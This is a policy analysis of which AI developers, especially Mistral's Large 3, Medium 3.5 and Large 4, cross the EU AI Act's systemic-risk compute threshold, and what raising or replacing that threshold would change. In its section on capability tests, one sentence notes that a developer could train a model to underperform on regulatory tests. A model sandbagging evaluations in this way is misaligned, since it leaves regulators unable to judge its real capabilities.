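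The investigations would also test how well the AI Office can check what providers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, The Future Society and other organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on firms' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including the compute figures. A difference of 3% in a training run's compute could decide whether Article 55 applies to DeepSeek, but the exact figure hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both well above the threshold.

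## Which European developers are covered

Mistral has the only two European models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2. Europe builds few large models overall. Epoch AI had counted 45 EU models above 10^23 FLOP, and about 4% of them were also above 10^25, compared with about 8% for American models and 2% for Chinese ones. The EU share is weak evidence because it is based on only two models, and neither model's compute estimate is precise enough to show which side of the threshold it is on.

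### Mistral Large and Large 2

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was trained with roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It divided the known cost of the training run by the hourly price that the French cloud company Scaleway charges for chips, then converted the resulting chip-hours into compute. Given the uncertainty in this method, the model is about as likely to be below the threshold as above it. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour than Scaleway's price, or if its chips ran 10% slower than assumed, the model is at the threshold or just below it. If Mistral got a bulk discount, the model is further above it.

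Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based partly on Mistral's training cluster and partly on benchmark scores. Benchmark estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be from 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold, to 4.6 × 10^25.

The model's size provides a check on Epoch AI's estimate. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists Large 2 as a dense model with 123 billion parameters and an undisclosed number of training tokens. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP at 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a day earlier, and the tracker gives 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which came out two months later. At those token counts, Large 2 would have taken between 1.2 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate would require about 28 trillion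 tokens, which would have been a lot for 2024. Large 2 is probably over the threshold, but by less than Epoch AI estimates.

Mistral has no systemic-risk duties for either model yet, because the 2027 deadline for older models covers both. If Mistral stops offering them before then, nobody may ever need to settle the question.

### Large 3

The next flagship has no such grace period. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 in December 2025 and reported that it had trained the model from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. It reaches the threshold at

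10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 billion) ≈ 41 trillion tokens.

Even this figure is slightly too low for text. Mistral's model card lists 39 billion active parameters in the language model and about 2.5 billion in a part that processes images. Text tokens use only the 39 billion, which raises the crossing point to 43 trillion tokens.

No outsider knows how many tokens Mistral used. *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, NVIDIA's page for the model, describes the training dataset as "Undisclosed". The public summary that every provider must publish would not help much, because the official template's highest size category for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

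The hardware allows another estimate. An H200 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion operations) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 of them perform about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second and take 98 days to reach the threshold. At 20%, they take 195 days. If Mistral trained in 8-bit arithmetic, both periods halve. Mistral had more than 16 months between Large 2 and Large 3, so it had time for a 98-day run.

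Mistral Large 3 is probably below 10^25 FLOP. The token count is the better guide to its training compute. DeepSeek used about 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and Moonshot used about 30.5 trillion for Kimi K2.5, and both models came out after Large 3. With 33 trillion tokens, Large 3 would have taken 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Later training could have raised the total above the threshold only if it made up about a fifth of that total. Mistral describes this version in its model card as "not a dedicated reasoning model", which makes this less likely.

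Large 3's total training compute may have risen since its release. Mistral promised a reasoning version when it released the model. If the company makes one by training Large 3 further, the additional compute counts towards Large 3's total.

### Medium 3.5

Mistral's model names are a poor guide to which models are covered. Medium 3.5, from April 2026, has less than a fifth of Large 3's parameters but is more likely to be over the threshold because it is dense. Training its 128 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would take 10^25 FLOP.

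The table compares Mistral's models on this basis. The last two columns show how much pre-training compute each model would have needed if Mistral had trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and on as much as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | FLOP at 15.6 trillion tokens | FLOP at 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 (2024) | 123 billion | 13.6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
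| Ministral 3 14B (2025) | 14 billion | 119 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Large 3 (2025) | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Medium 3.5 (2026) | 128 billion | 13.0 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Large 4 (2026) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Medium 3.5 would be over the threshold even if Mistral had trained it on the smaller, 2024 amount of text. Mistral does not appear to have published a token count, so it may have used even less. For example, it could have distilled the model from a larger one, which usually takes fewer tokens. But the larger model's forward passes seem to count too, so distillation would reduce the compute counted under the Commission's rules by a smaller proportion than it reduces the text.

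When Mistral's duties begin may depend on whether Medium 3.5 came from the same pre-training run as Medium 3. Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, before the duties on general-purpose models applied, so if the two models share a run, the 2027 deadline may also apply to Medium 3.5. If Mistral started again with a new run, it has owed the heavier duties since April 2026 at the latest. The version number hints at a shared run, but this is weak evidence because companies choose version numbers for marketing.

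### Large 4

Large 4 is Mistral's most capable model and the hardest to classify. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and said the model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. It also said it trained the model from scratch, so the 2027 deadline can't apply. The model was on the market from the first day of the preview because customers could use it through a paid online service, three weeks before anyone could download the weights.

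Sources disagree slightly about Large 4's size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion active parameters, the higher figure. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that this figure includes the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back. The difference would matter little for most models, but it lowers the number of training tokens at which Large 4 crosses the threshold from 34 trillion to 32 trillion, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion for V4-Pro falls between the two. The embedding layer takes almost no arithmetic to look up a token, while the output layer performs a multiplication for every token, so the right parameter count is somewhere between the two figures.

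Large 4 is the only recent Mistral model with a published training time. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training took roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral's own figure is 3,800 chips. To reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, each of the 3,800 chips would have to sustain about 510 teraFLOP per second. A Grace Blackwell chip peaks at roughly 2,500 teraFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so this requires about 20% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range. At 40% utilisation, training would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

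That higher figure is probably too high. If all that compute had gone into pre-training, Mistral would have needed 67 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used. More likely, utilisation was lower, which is common for mixture-of-experts models because the chips have to keep exchanging data, or a good part of the two months went on reinforcement learning, which uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training.

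After the preview, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks. The same cluster was serving the preview to customers. Even if only half the chips were free for training and they ran at 10% of their peak speed, the extra training would have added about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to take a model from 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to above the threshold.

Large 4 is more likely than not to be a systemic-risk model, though the evidence is not conclusive. The hardware estimate reaches the threshold on pessimistic assumptions, and the token estimate reaches it on fairly ordinary ones once later training is included. But the two-month figure is rounded, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that time the chips spent idle. Mistral owes the heavier duties if it has even one systemic-risk model, so it avoids them today only if Large 4 is below the threshold and Medium 3.5 is either below it too or covered by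 the 2027 deadline.

#### Whether Mistral could argue for an exception

If Large 4 is over the threshold, Mistral has a better argument for an exception than the large American firms. The model can't be far over, which the Commission takes into account, and it is less capable than the leading models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Large 4 solved 41% of the tasks, compared with 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the preview of Large 4 about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, neither of which is its developer's strongest model. Maier calls Large 4 "mid-pack" in the title of his review.

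Mistral's advertising, however, would make it awkward for the company to tell the Commission that its model manifestly lacks high-impact capabilities. Mistral calls the model "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and reports that the preview ranked among the top five on Artificial Analysis' index of cyber skills. A regulator would be interested in that claim because helping attackers break into computer systems is one of the main systemic risks in the Code of Practice.

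The cyber scores are less impressive than they look, though. On one test in the index, in which a model must reproduce and then repair a real software flaw, the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, and these refusals don't show whether the two American models have the capability. By the end of October, Mistral's own chart of the index also showed two Chinese open models, from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, ahead of Large 4.

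The Commission could reasonably go either way on such an application, but the high standard of proof makes a refusal more likely.

### How Mistral classifies its own models

On its legal page for Large 3, Mistral classifies both the base model and the instruction-tuned version as a "General Purpose AI Model". The page does not mention systemic risk.

This fits the estimate that Large 3 is below the threshold, but it is weak evidence, because every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose AI model, so the label would be true either way. Still, a company that keeps a column for legal classification would presumably use it to mark systemic-risk models if it had any. The only information on Medium 3.5 is second-hand. ConductAtlas' *EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Classification*, an analysis of the model card that appears to be automated, finds that Mistral presents the model as general-purpose,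 but gives this reading only medium confidence.

Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework of the kind the Code of Practice requires for systemic-risk models, or to have announced that it has notified the Commission of such a model. But it could have done everything the law requires for Large 4 without anyone outside the AI Office knowing. Notifications are confidential unless the provider or the Commission chooses to reveal them, and signatories of the Code, which Mistral signed in 2025, have to publish a summary of their framework only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

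Some of what Mistral did before releasing the weights looks like the work the Code requires. It gave cybersecurity experts, selected partners and state authorities a preview version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" so that they could look for dangers in realistic conditions. But a company may run such tests because its customers include banks and governments, and Mistral also used the preview to collect feedback on the product, so the tests don't show which duties Mistral thinks it has.

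Being European exempts Mistral from only one duty, appointing an authorised representative, so it has nine of the ten duties in the earlier table for a systemic-risk model. If Large 4 turns out to be below the threshold, Mistral has four duties for it, because the model's licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption. Large 3's licence does qualify, so if that model is below the threshold, Mistral needs only a copyright policy and a training summary for it. Mistral nevertheless offers documentation for Large 3 on its legal site, perhaps because business customers ask for it.

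### Other European developers

After Mistral's models, the European model closest to the threshold is Apertus, which comes from outside the EU. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 as a fully open model, with its training data and code as well as its weights. They trained the larger version, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The table compares it with two smaller projects.

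| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| EuroLLM-22B | European research consortium | 22 billion | 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Pharia-1-LLM-7B | Aleph Alpha (Germany) | 7 billion | 7.7 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |

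Apertus would cross the compute threshold if it were trained on about 9 trillion more tokens, less than most large developers now use in a single training run. The Swiss team would then have to meet all ten duties, including appointing a representative in the Union, if it placed the model on the EU market. Very few duties apply to the team now because Apertus has a standard open-source licence.

The Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a public university that gives a model away could argue that the model is not on the market. The Swiss developers have not relied on this argument. They publish a training summary for the AI Act alongside the model.

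EuroLLM-22B would need 19 times as much training compute to reach the systemic-risk threshold, and Aleph Alpha's Pharia about 31 times as much. Both exceed 10^23 FLOP by enough to count as general-purpose AI models, so the Act's lighter duties for such models can apply to their developers. The Commission could in theory designate them as systemic-risk models, but their capabilities are far below those of the leading models.

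OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, is a more ambitious public project. It brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for all the official EU languages, with a budget of €37.4 million and time on public supercomputers. If one of its models crossed the threshold, the Commission would normally treat the coordinator, Charles University in Prague, as the provider. The systemic-risk duties would be unusual work for a university, though the companies in the consortium would help.

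Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, is below the threshold because image models take far less compute to train than large language models. Epoch AI found no image model above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. It used Stable Diffusion 3 as its reference point, which took less than 10^23 FLOP, or under 1% of the threshold. Several founders of Black Forest Labs worked on that model before they started the company. A successor trained with twenty times as much compute would still be under 20% of the threshold.

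Video generators, by contrast, may take enough compute to train to cross the threshold. Meta's Movie Gen was only slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were over it. A European image company that moved into video at the same scale could become a provider of a systemic-risk model without building a chatbot, provided its model was general enough to count as general-purpose.

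### Who could cross next

Mistral is again the obvious candidate to cross the threshold, if it has not done so already. Co-founder Guillaume Lample told Franzen that Large 4 was a first version of the giant model its fans had been joking about, and that larger ones would follow. A successor with twice as many active parameters would reach the threshold after training on 17 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek now uses. Mistral's next flagship therefore seems very unlikely to stay below 10^25 FLOP.

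Hardware will not stop it. Nolan reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, which the company's vice president of science called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Mistral announced a much bigger installation in June 2025, with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips in its first phase. At 40% utilisation, each of these chips performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so together they perform 1.8 × 10^19 and reach the threshold in

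10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 560,000 seconds, or about six and a half days.

The same calculation for other European machines gives the following figures. They assume 16-bit arithmetic and that one training run has the whole machine.

| Machine | Chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's cluster for Large 3 | 3,000 H200 | 98 | 195 |
| Mistral's cluster for Large 4 | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 30 | 61 |
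| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 GH200 | 12 | 24 |
| Mistral's announced installation | 18,000 Grace Blackwell | 6.4 | 13 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000, assumed to be Grace Blackwell | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The last row refers to the AI gigafactories, large computing centres that the Commission announced in February 2025 and wants to build with public and private money. It plans up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. One gigafactory could train a model over the threshold in little more than a day.

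In practice, training would take longer than these times, because no developer gets a whole machine for training. Mistral rents computing power to customers and needs chips to run its own products. JUPITER serves scientists in many fields, and a project that received a tenth of it would need about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The gigafactories will also have many users, but a start-up with 5% of one, or 5,000 chips, would still reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days.

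Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Reaching the threshold takes about 2.8 million chip-hours if each chip runs at 10^15 FLOP per second. At €4 per chip-hour, that costs €11 million, plus staff, data and experiments. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 alone and has since agreed a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden, according to the software consultancy IntuitionLabs. Even OpenEuroLLM's budget is more than three times the €11 million, although that budget has to cover much more than one training run.

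More European organisations could already cross the threshold than have done so, and many of them have chosen to build smaller models. Aleph Alpha's customers, for instance, mostly want a model that works well in German and runs on their own computers, and using 10^25 FLOP to train one would waste money. New computing centres make the threshold easier to cross but give developers no particular reason to cross it.

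If a bank and a carmaker each train a large model in the same gigafactory and release it under their own names, each is the provider of its own model, and the gigafactory's operator has no obligations under Article 55. The next European firm with systemic-risk duties could therefore be one not known as an AI developer. Mistral already sells a service called Forge, which lets companies build models on their own data with the tools Mistral used for Large 4. Most of these projects will be far too small to trigger systemic-risk duties, whether the customer modifies an existing Mistral model or trains its own from scratch.

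## How the set of covered firms changes if the threshold stays or moves

The French firm from the opening example can end up with the systemic-risk duties without ever raising its budget. Its first model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trains one new model a year and each euro buys 40% more computation every year, its next three models will take about 5.6, 7.8 and 11 × 10^24 FLOP, and the last will be over the threshold. If the firm also doubles its budget in the first year, its next model will be over.

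Meanwhile, the leading firms move further ahead. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Roughly threefold comes from higher spending on chips, and the rest from better hardware and longer runs. xAI's Grok-3 was at 46 times the threshold in February 2025, so at that rate the largest run would reach about a thousand times the threshold by February 2027. The law would then presume that a model matches the most advanced ones even if it was trained with a thousandth of their compute.

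### Epoch AI's projection

For its May 2025 projection, Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run of each future year from spending on the computing cluster, the computation each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then used the pattern of past years to estimate how other models would be distributed below that maximum, adjusting for how many come within a factor of ten of it. Finally, it projected how many notable models developers would release, drew that many at random from the distribution, and counted those above a given threshold.

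Three of the six inputs vary between its scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of those, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027** | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
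| **Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The estimates for 2027, less than two years away, differ by a factor of eight, but the count rises in every scenario. In the conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster stops growing once developers finish what they are already building, yet 61 models still exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030 because each year's new models add to the total.

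The projection counts a base model and any models its developer later trains from it as one model, much as the Commission does. It includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record, so it misses more models the further a threshold falls below the compute used to train the largest ones. At least 324 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP as of May 2025, but only 156 of them were notable.

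We can't check the projection against a public count, because Epoch AI's list of large models stops in mid-2025. The open-weight models of 2026 give partial evidence. Among those in the earlier tables with a published size, Kimi K3 probably took the most compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. If about 30 models are now above 10^26, nearly all of them must come from developers that keep their figures secret. That is plausible, since the leading American laboratories do, but outsiders cannot check it.

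The evidence is better on which firms reach the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Since mid-2025, Moonshot has probably crossed it, Mistral has probably crossed it again, and DeepSeek is roughly at it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months.

### The 5 to 15 providers

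The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they derive this range from the Act's definition of systemic risk, reasoning that only a few firms can be at the frontier at any one time.

The number of covered firms is probably still close to that assumption. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included models from twelve developers, including Mistral. Adding Moonshot and DeepSeek would make 14, though a few of these may not offer a large model in Europe. The chairs warned of "hundreds" of models within a few years. The list had 33 models, nearly three per developer, and at that ratio 200 models would mean about 70 developers. The number would probably be lower, because the firms already on the list keep releasing new models.

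The chairs' assumption fits the set of covered firms less well. Mistral's Large 4 is probably over the threshold, although it is in the middle of the field and several developers have clearly better models. The European Commission describes the firms with systemic-risk duties as "providers of the most advanced models", which fits Mistral poorly.

The chairs proposed four remedies: updating the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the classification, adding thresholds based on something other than compute, and announcing that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. They also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. If the Commission reviewed the threshold that often and Epoch AI's trend continued, the compute used for the largest training run would grow about 21-fold between reviews.

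### The power to amend the threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which lets it change certain parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Under Article 97, the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Article 51(3) sets no date for amendments, so the Commission largely decides when one is necessary.

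The article gives more efficient hardware and better algorithms as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold, but they support opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The Commission noticed both developments in early 2025, when its spokesperson discussed DeepSeek's low compute with Pinsent Masons and said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold. The law firm thought that raising the threshold would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

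The Commission can also use a delegated act to supplement the "benchmarks and indicators" for high-impact capabilities, so it could add capability tests alongside the compute threshold. Removing compute from the law altogether would probably require new legislation.

### Who wants a change

On 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties took effect that August. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the request was part of France's proposals to simplify EU law, and that the French economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral.

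*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. On the estimates above, Mistral is the only firm in either country that would clearly benefit now. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already lets providers contest the classification, so the experts presumably wanted a faster and more predictable procedure, as the chairs did.

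The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) summarises an internal list of the Commission's priorities that the press saw in February 2026. According to the list, a delegated act on the compute threshold was "tentatively scheduled for 2026", while further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models was unlikely to be finished that year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

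No decision appears to have followed. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, does not include a new threshold. The Commission has less than four weeks left to meet its tentative schedule, if it still intends to.

### What each option would mean for four firms

To compare the options, take four firms that offer their models in Europe:

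- a leading American laboratory whose newest model took at least as much compute as Grok-3, or 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP
- Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it learned from 33 trillion tokens
- Mistral, assuming that Large 4 is slightly over 10^25 FLOP
- a new European company that rents 5,000 chips for four weeks and trains its first large model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well behind the leaders in capability

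The table shows which firms would owe the systemic-risk duties. "No" means the firm would owe them only if the Commission designated its model.

| Option | American laboratory | Moonshot | Mistral | New European company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raise to 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10% of the largest training run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Depends on the test | No |
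| Keep 10^25, with easier exceptions | Yes | Yes | Perhaps only at first | Only at first |

#### Keeping 10^25

A fixed threshold covers all four firms, including the new company, whose model adds little risk beyond what better models already pose. It is at least predictable, because a firm can tell before training whether it will be covered, without knowing anything about its competitors. But the AI Office will receive more and more notifications and reports about models far less capable than the leading ones, with limited staff to read them.

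#### Raising it to 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have been far too high in mid-2025, when Epoch AI estimated that only xAI had a model above it. The other leading laboratories have presumably passed it since then.

If the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about 18 months of growth. Similarly, Epoch AI's median scenario has about as many models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 as it found above 10^25 in mid-2025. Mistral's relief might also be short, because the 18,000 chips it announced in 2025 could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days at 40% utilisation.

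A higher threshold would also make providers of more European companies that adapt another firm's model without knowing its training compute. These companies can use much less compute before they become providers if the original is not a systemic-risk model. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be a systemic-risk model, and the limit for modifying it would fall from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Companies that became providers this way would have only the lighter duties.

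#### A share of the largest training run

A relative threshold would rise automatically with the largest training run. If the Commission set it at 10% of that run's compute, it would cover about seven new notable models in 2026 and 11 in 2030 on Epoch AI's median trend, which is close to what the chairs had in mind. Moonshot, Mistral and the new company would not be covered even if Grok-3's were still the largest run, since 10% of its compute is 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

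But one firm's spending would then decide whether its competitors were covered. On the mid-2025 estimates, Grok-3 would have raised the threshold above the training compute of Meta's and Anthropic's largest models (3.8 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP), even though those models were no less capable than before. Firms also keep their compute secret, so a provider could not work out the threshold alone. The Commission would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold, perhaps once a year.

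#### Capability tests

Of the options in the table, testing what a model can do is closest to the Act's definition, and it is the only one that could cover Moonshot from the start without also covering the new company. Moonshot's K3 was very near the frontier when it came out, whatever its training compute.

Whether Mistral is covered would depend on the choice of test, since Large 4 compares much better with the leading models on cyber skills than on general coding. Recital 111 would also let the Commission consider the number of users. A firm might then be covered because it has many European business customers, and Mistral is more likely than most firms to have them.

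The Commission can start from studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 on identifying high-impact capabilities and on using a model's reach as a criterion. Timing is a practical problem because most tests need a finished model. A developer that wants to avoid the duties could also train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or submit a version that refuses the hardest tasks. The AI Office would need to run its own tests, and a compute figure would still help it decide which models to test.

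#### Easier exceptions

The Commission could instead keep the threshold at 10^25 and make it easier for providers to show that their models are not among the most advanced. For example, it could promise a decision within a month and publish benchmark scores below which it would normally accept the provider's case. The new company would submit its results and be released from the obligations. Mistral would have a reasonable chance of release, unless its cyber scores counted against it. Moonshot would be refused because of its scores, and the American laboratory would have little reason to apply.

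The advantage of this is that the firm with the most information has to produce the evidence, and the AI Office hears about every large model before deciding which ones matter. But every firm over the threshold would still have to notify, and under the present law it would owe the full duties until the Commission accepted its arguments. Even a month of compliance might be expensive for a small company. The chairs' fourth remedy, enforcing the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models, would help during the wait, but a firm that relied on it would still be legally covered if the Commission changed its mind.

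### What a higher threshold would release along with Mistral

The case for raising the threshold is strongest for a firm like Mistral, which is probably just over it and does not have one of the best models. But its Chinese competitors use about the same amount of compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 both have 49 billion active parameters, so they used the same amount of pre-training compute if they were trained on the same amount of text. Kimi K3 used perhaps twice as much. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might fall between K3 and Large 4, but the next version of either model could easily reverse their order.

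Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce DeepSeek's duties the most, from ten to two, if V4-Pro is over the current threshold and meets the conditions for the open-source exemption. Moonshot would go from ten duties to five and Mistral from nine to four. Both would keep more duties than DeepSeek because their licences do not qualify for the exemption.

The Commission could still designate an efficient model that fell below the new threshold, and K3 would be an obvious candidate. But for an open-weight model, designation may come too late to do much good. The developer would have no duty to notify the Commission or to assess systemic risks before release. The Commission would probably learn how capable the model was only when the public did, and would have to prepare a reasoned decision while people were already downloading the weights. In February 2026, the Commission put off deciding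 how it will identify capable models below the threshold. If it raised the threshold before settling this, it would give up the pre-release assessment for such models, even though their developers cannot recall the weights once they are released.

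## Do the systemic-risk rules conflict with European sovereignty?

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, which assumes that the present one gets in the way of European AI. Defenders of the rules can reply with a short argument:

1. The heaviest duties apply only to providers of systemic-risk models.
2. Few of those providers are European.
3. The burden of a duty falls on the firm that owes it.
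4. The rules therefore do not hold Europe's own developers back, and so do not conflict with European sovereignty.

Only providers of systemic-risk models "must meet substantial risk management obligations", according to the legal study *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The claim that such duties do little harm to innovation goes back at least to *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that the non-profit The Future Society published as negotiations on the Act reached their final round. The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, five of them American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Inflection) and one Chinese (Baidu). It recommended stricter binding requirements for models of that size, "with great confidence that this would not hinder innovation".

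The Act clearly applies its heaviest duties only to systemic-risk models, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

### Why one European firm matters

Of the about 14 firms at or near the threshold, Mistral is the only one in the EU, and its Large 4 model is more likely than not over it. The number of EU firms affected doesn't settle whether the rules conflict with European sovereignty.

People who worry about Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models want at least one European firm that can build a substitute, and at the moment that firm is Mistral. A law that seriously weakened Mistral but spared a thousand other European software companies would harm this aim more than a law that slightly burdened them all.

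So the defenders also have to argue that the duties do little harm even to a firm that owes them. Whether that is true depends mostly on how much compliance costs.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying for a single model by adding up three items:

- **Internal evaluation.** Five extra employees work for three months on a model of 10^24 FLOP, at San Francisco salaries. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the work a third longer.
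- **External evaluation.** This costs about €100,000 at 10^24 FLOP and €410,000 at 10^26.
- **Documentation and quality management.** This costs €360,000 whatever the size of the model.

It then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of salaries.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share |
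|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the top row to the bottom, the investment grows 33-fold, while the compliance cost grows by only about 70%. So critics are right that compliance weighs more on smaller developers, even by the figures of an organisation that wanted stricter rules. However, the compliance cost is a small share of the investment in every row.

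They would be larger today for a new company, because The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips. Chips and other hardware made up more than 80% of the investment at 10^25 FLOP. A European company can now rent that much computation for about €11 million.

The new European company from the previous section rents 5,000 chips for four weeks, which costs €13.4 million at €4 per chip-hour. If staff and data cost another €10 million, compliance at €0.98 million adds about 4% to the cost of the model, ten times the share in the table.

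The estimate of compliance costs may also be too low. The Future Society based it on Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which it chose as the most demanding text proposed at the time. But the estimate leaves out the cost of protecting the weights against theft, and of monitoring the model and reporting incidents after release, all of which the Code of Practice now covers. It also assumes that the developer already has an adversarial testing team, as the companies studied did, but a new company might have to hire one.

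If the true cost is five times as high, about €4.9 million, it would add 21% to the cost of the new company's first model. The same sum is 0.3% of what Mistral raised in September 2025 alone.

The delay could cost the new company more than the staff. Its 5,000 chips cost €480,000 a day, so leaving them idle for two weeks during the risk assessment would cost €6.7 million. A sensible company would hand the chips back or start its next training run, but it would still reach its customers two weeks later, in a field where models become outdated quickly.

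#### Figures that measure something else

Much larger percentages also appear in this debate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might get around the Act, mentions costs of up to €400,000 and an overhead of up to 17% for "AI systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites the same figures but applies them to AI systems, the finished products. The 17% comes from a 2021 study, and the draft Act of that year contained no rules for general-purpose models.

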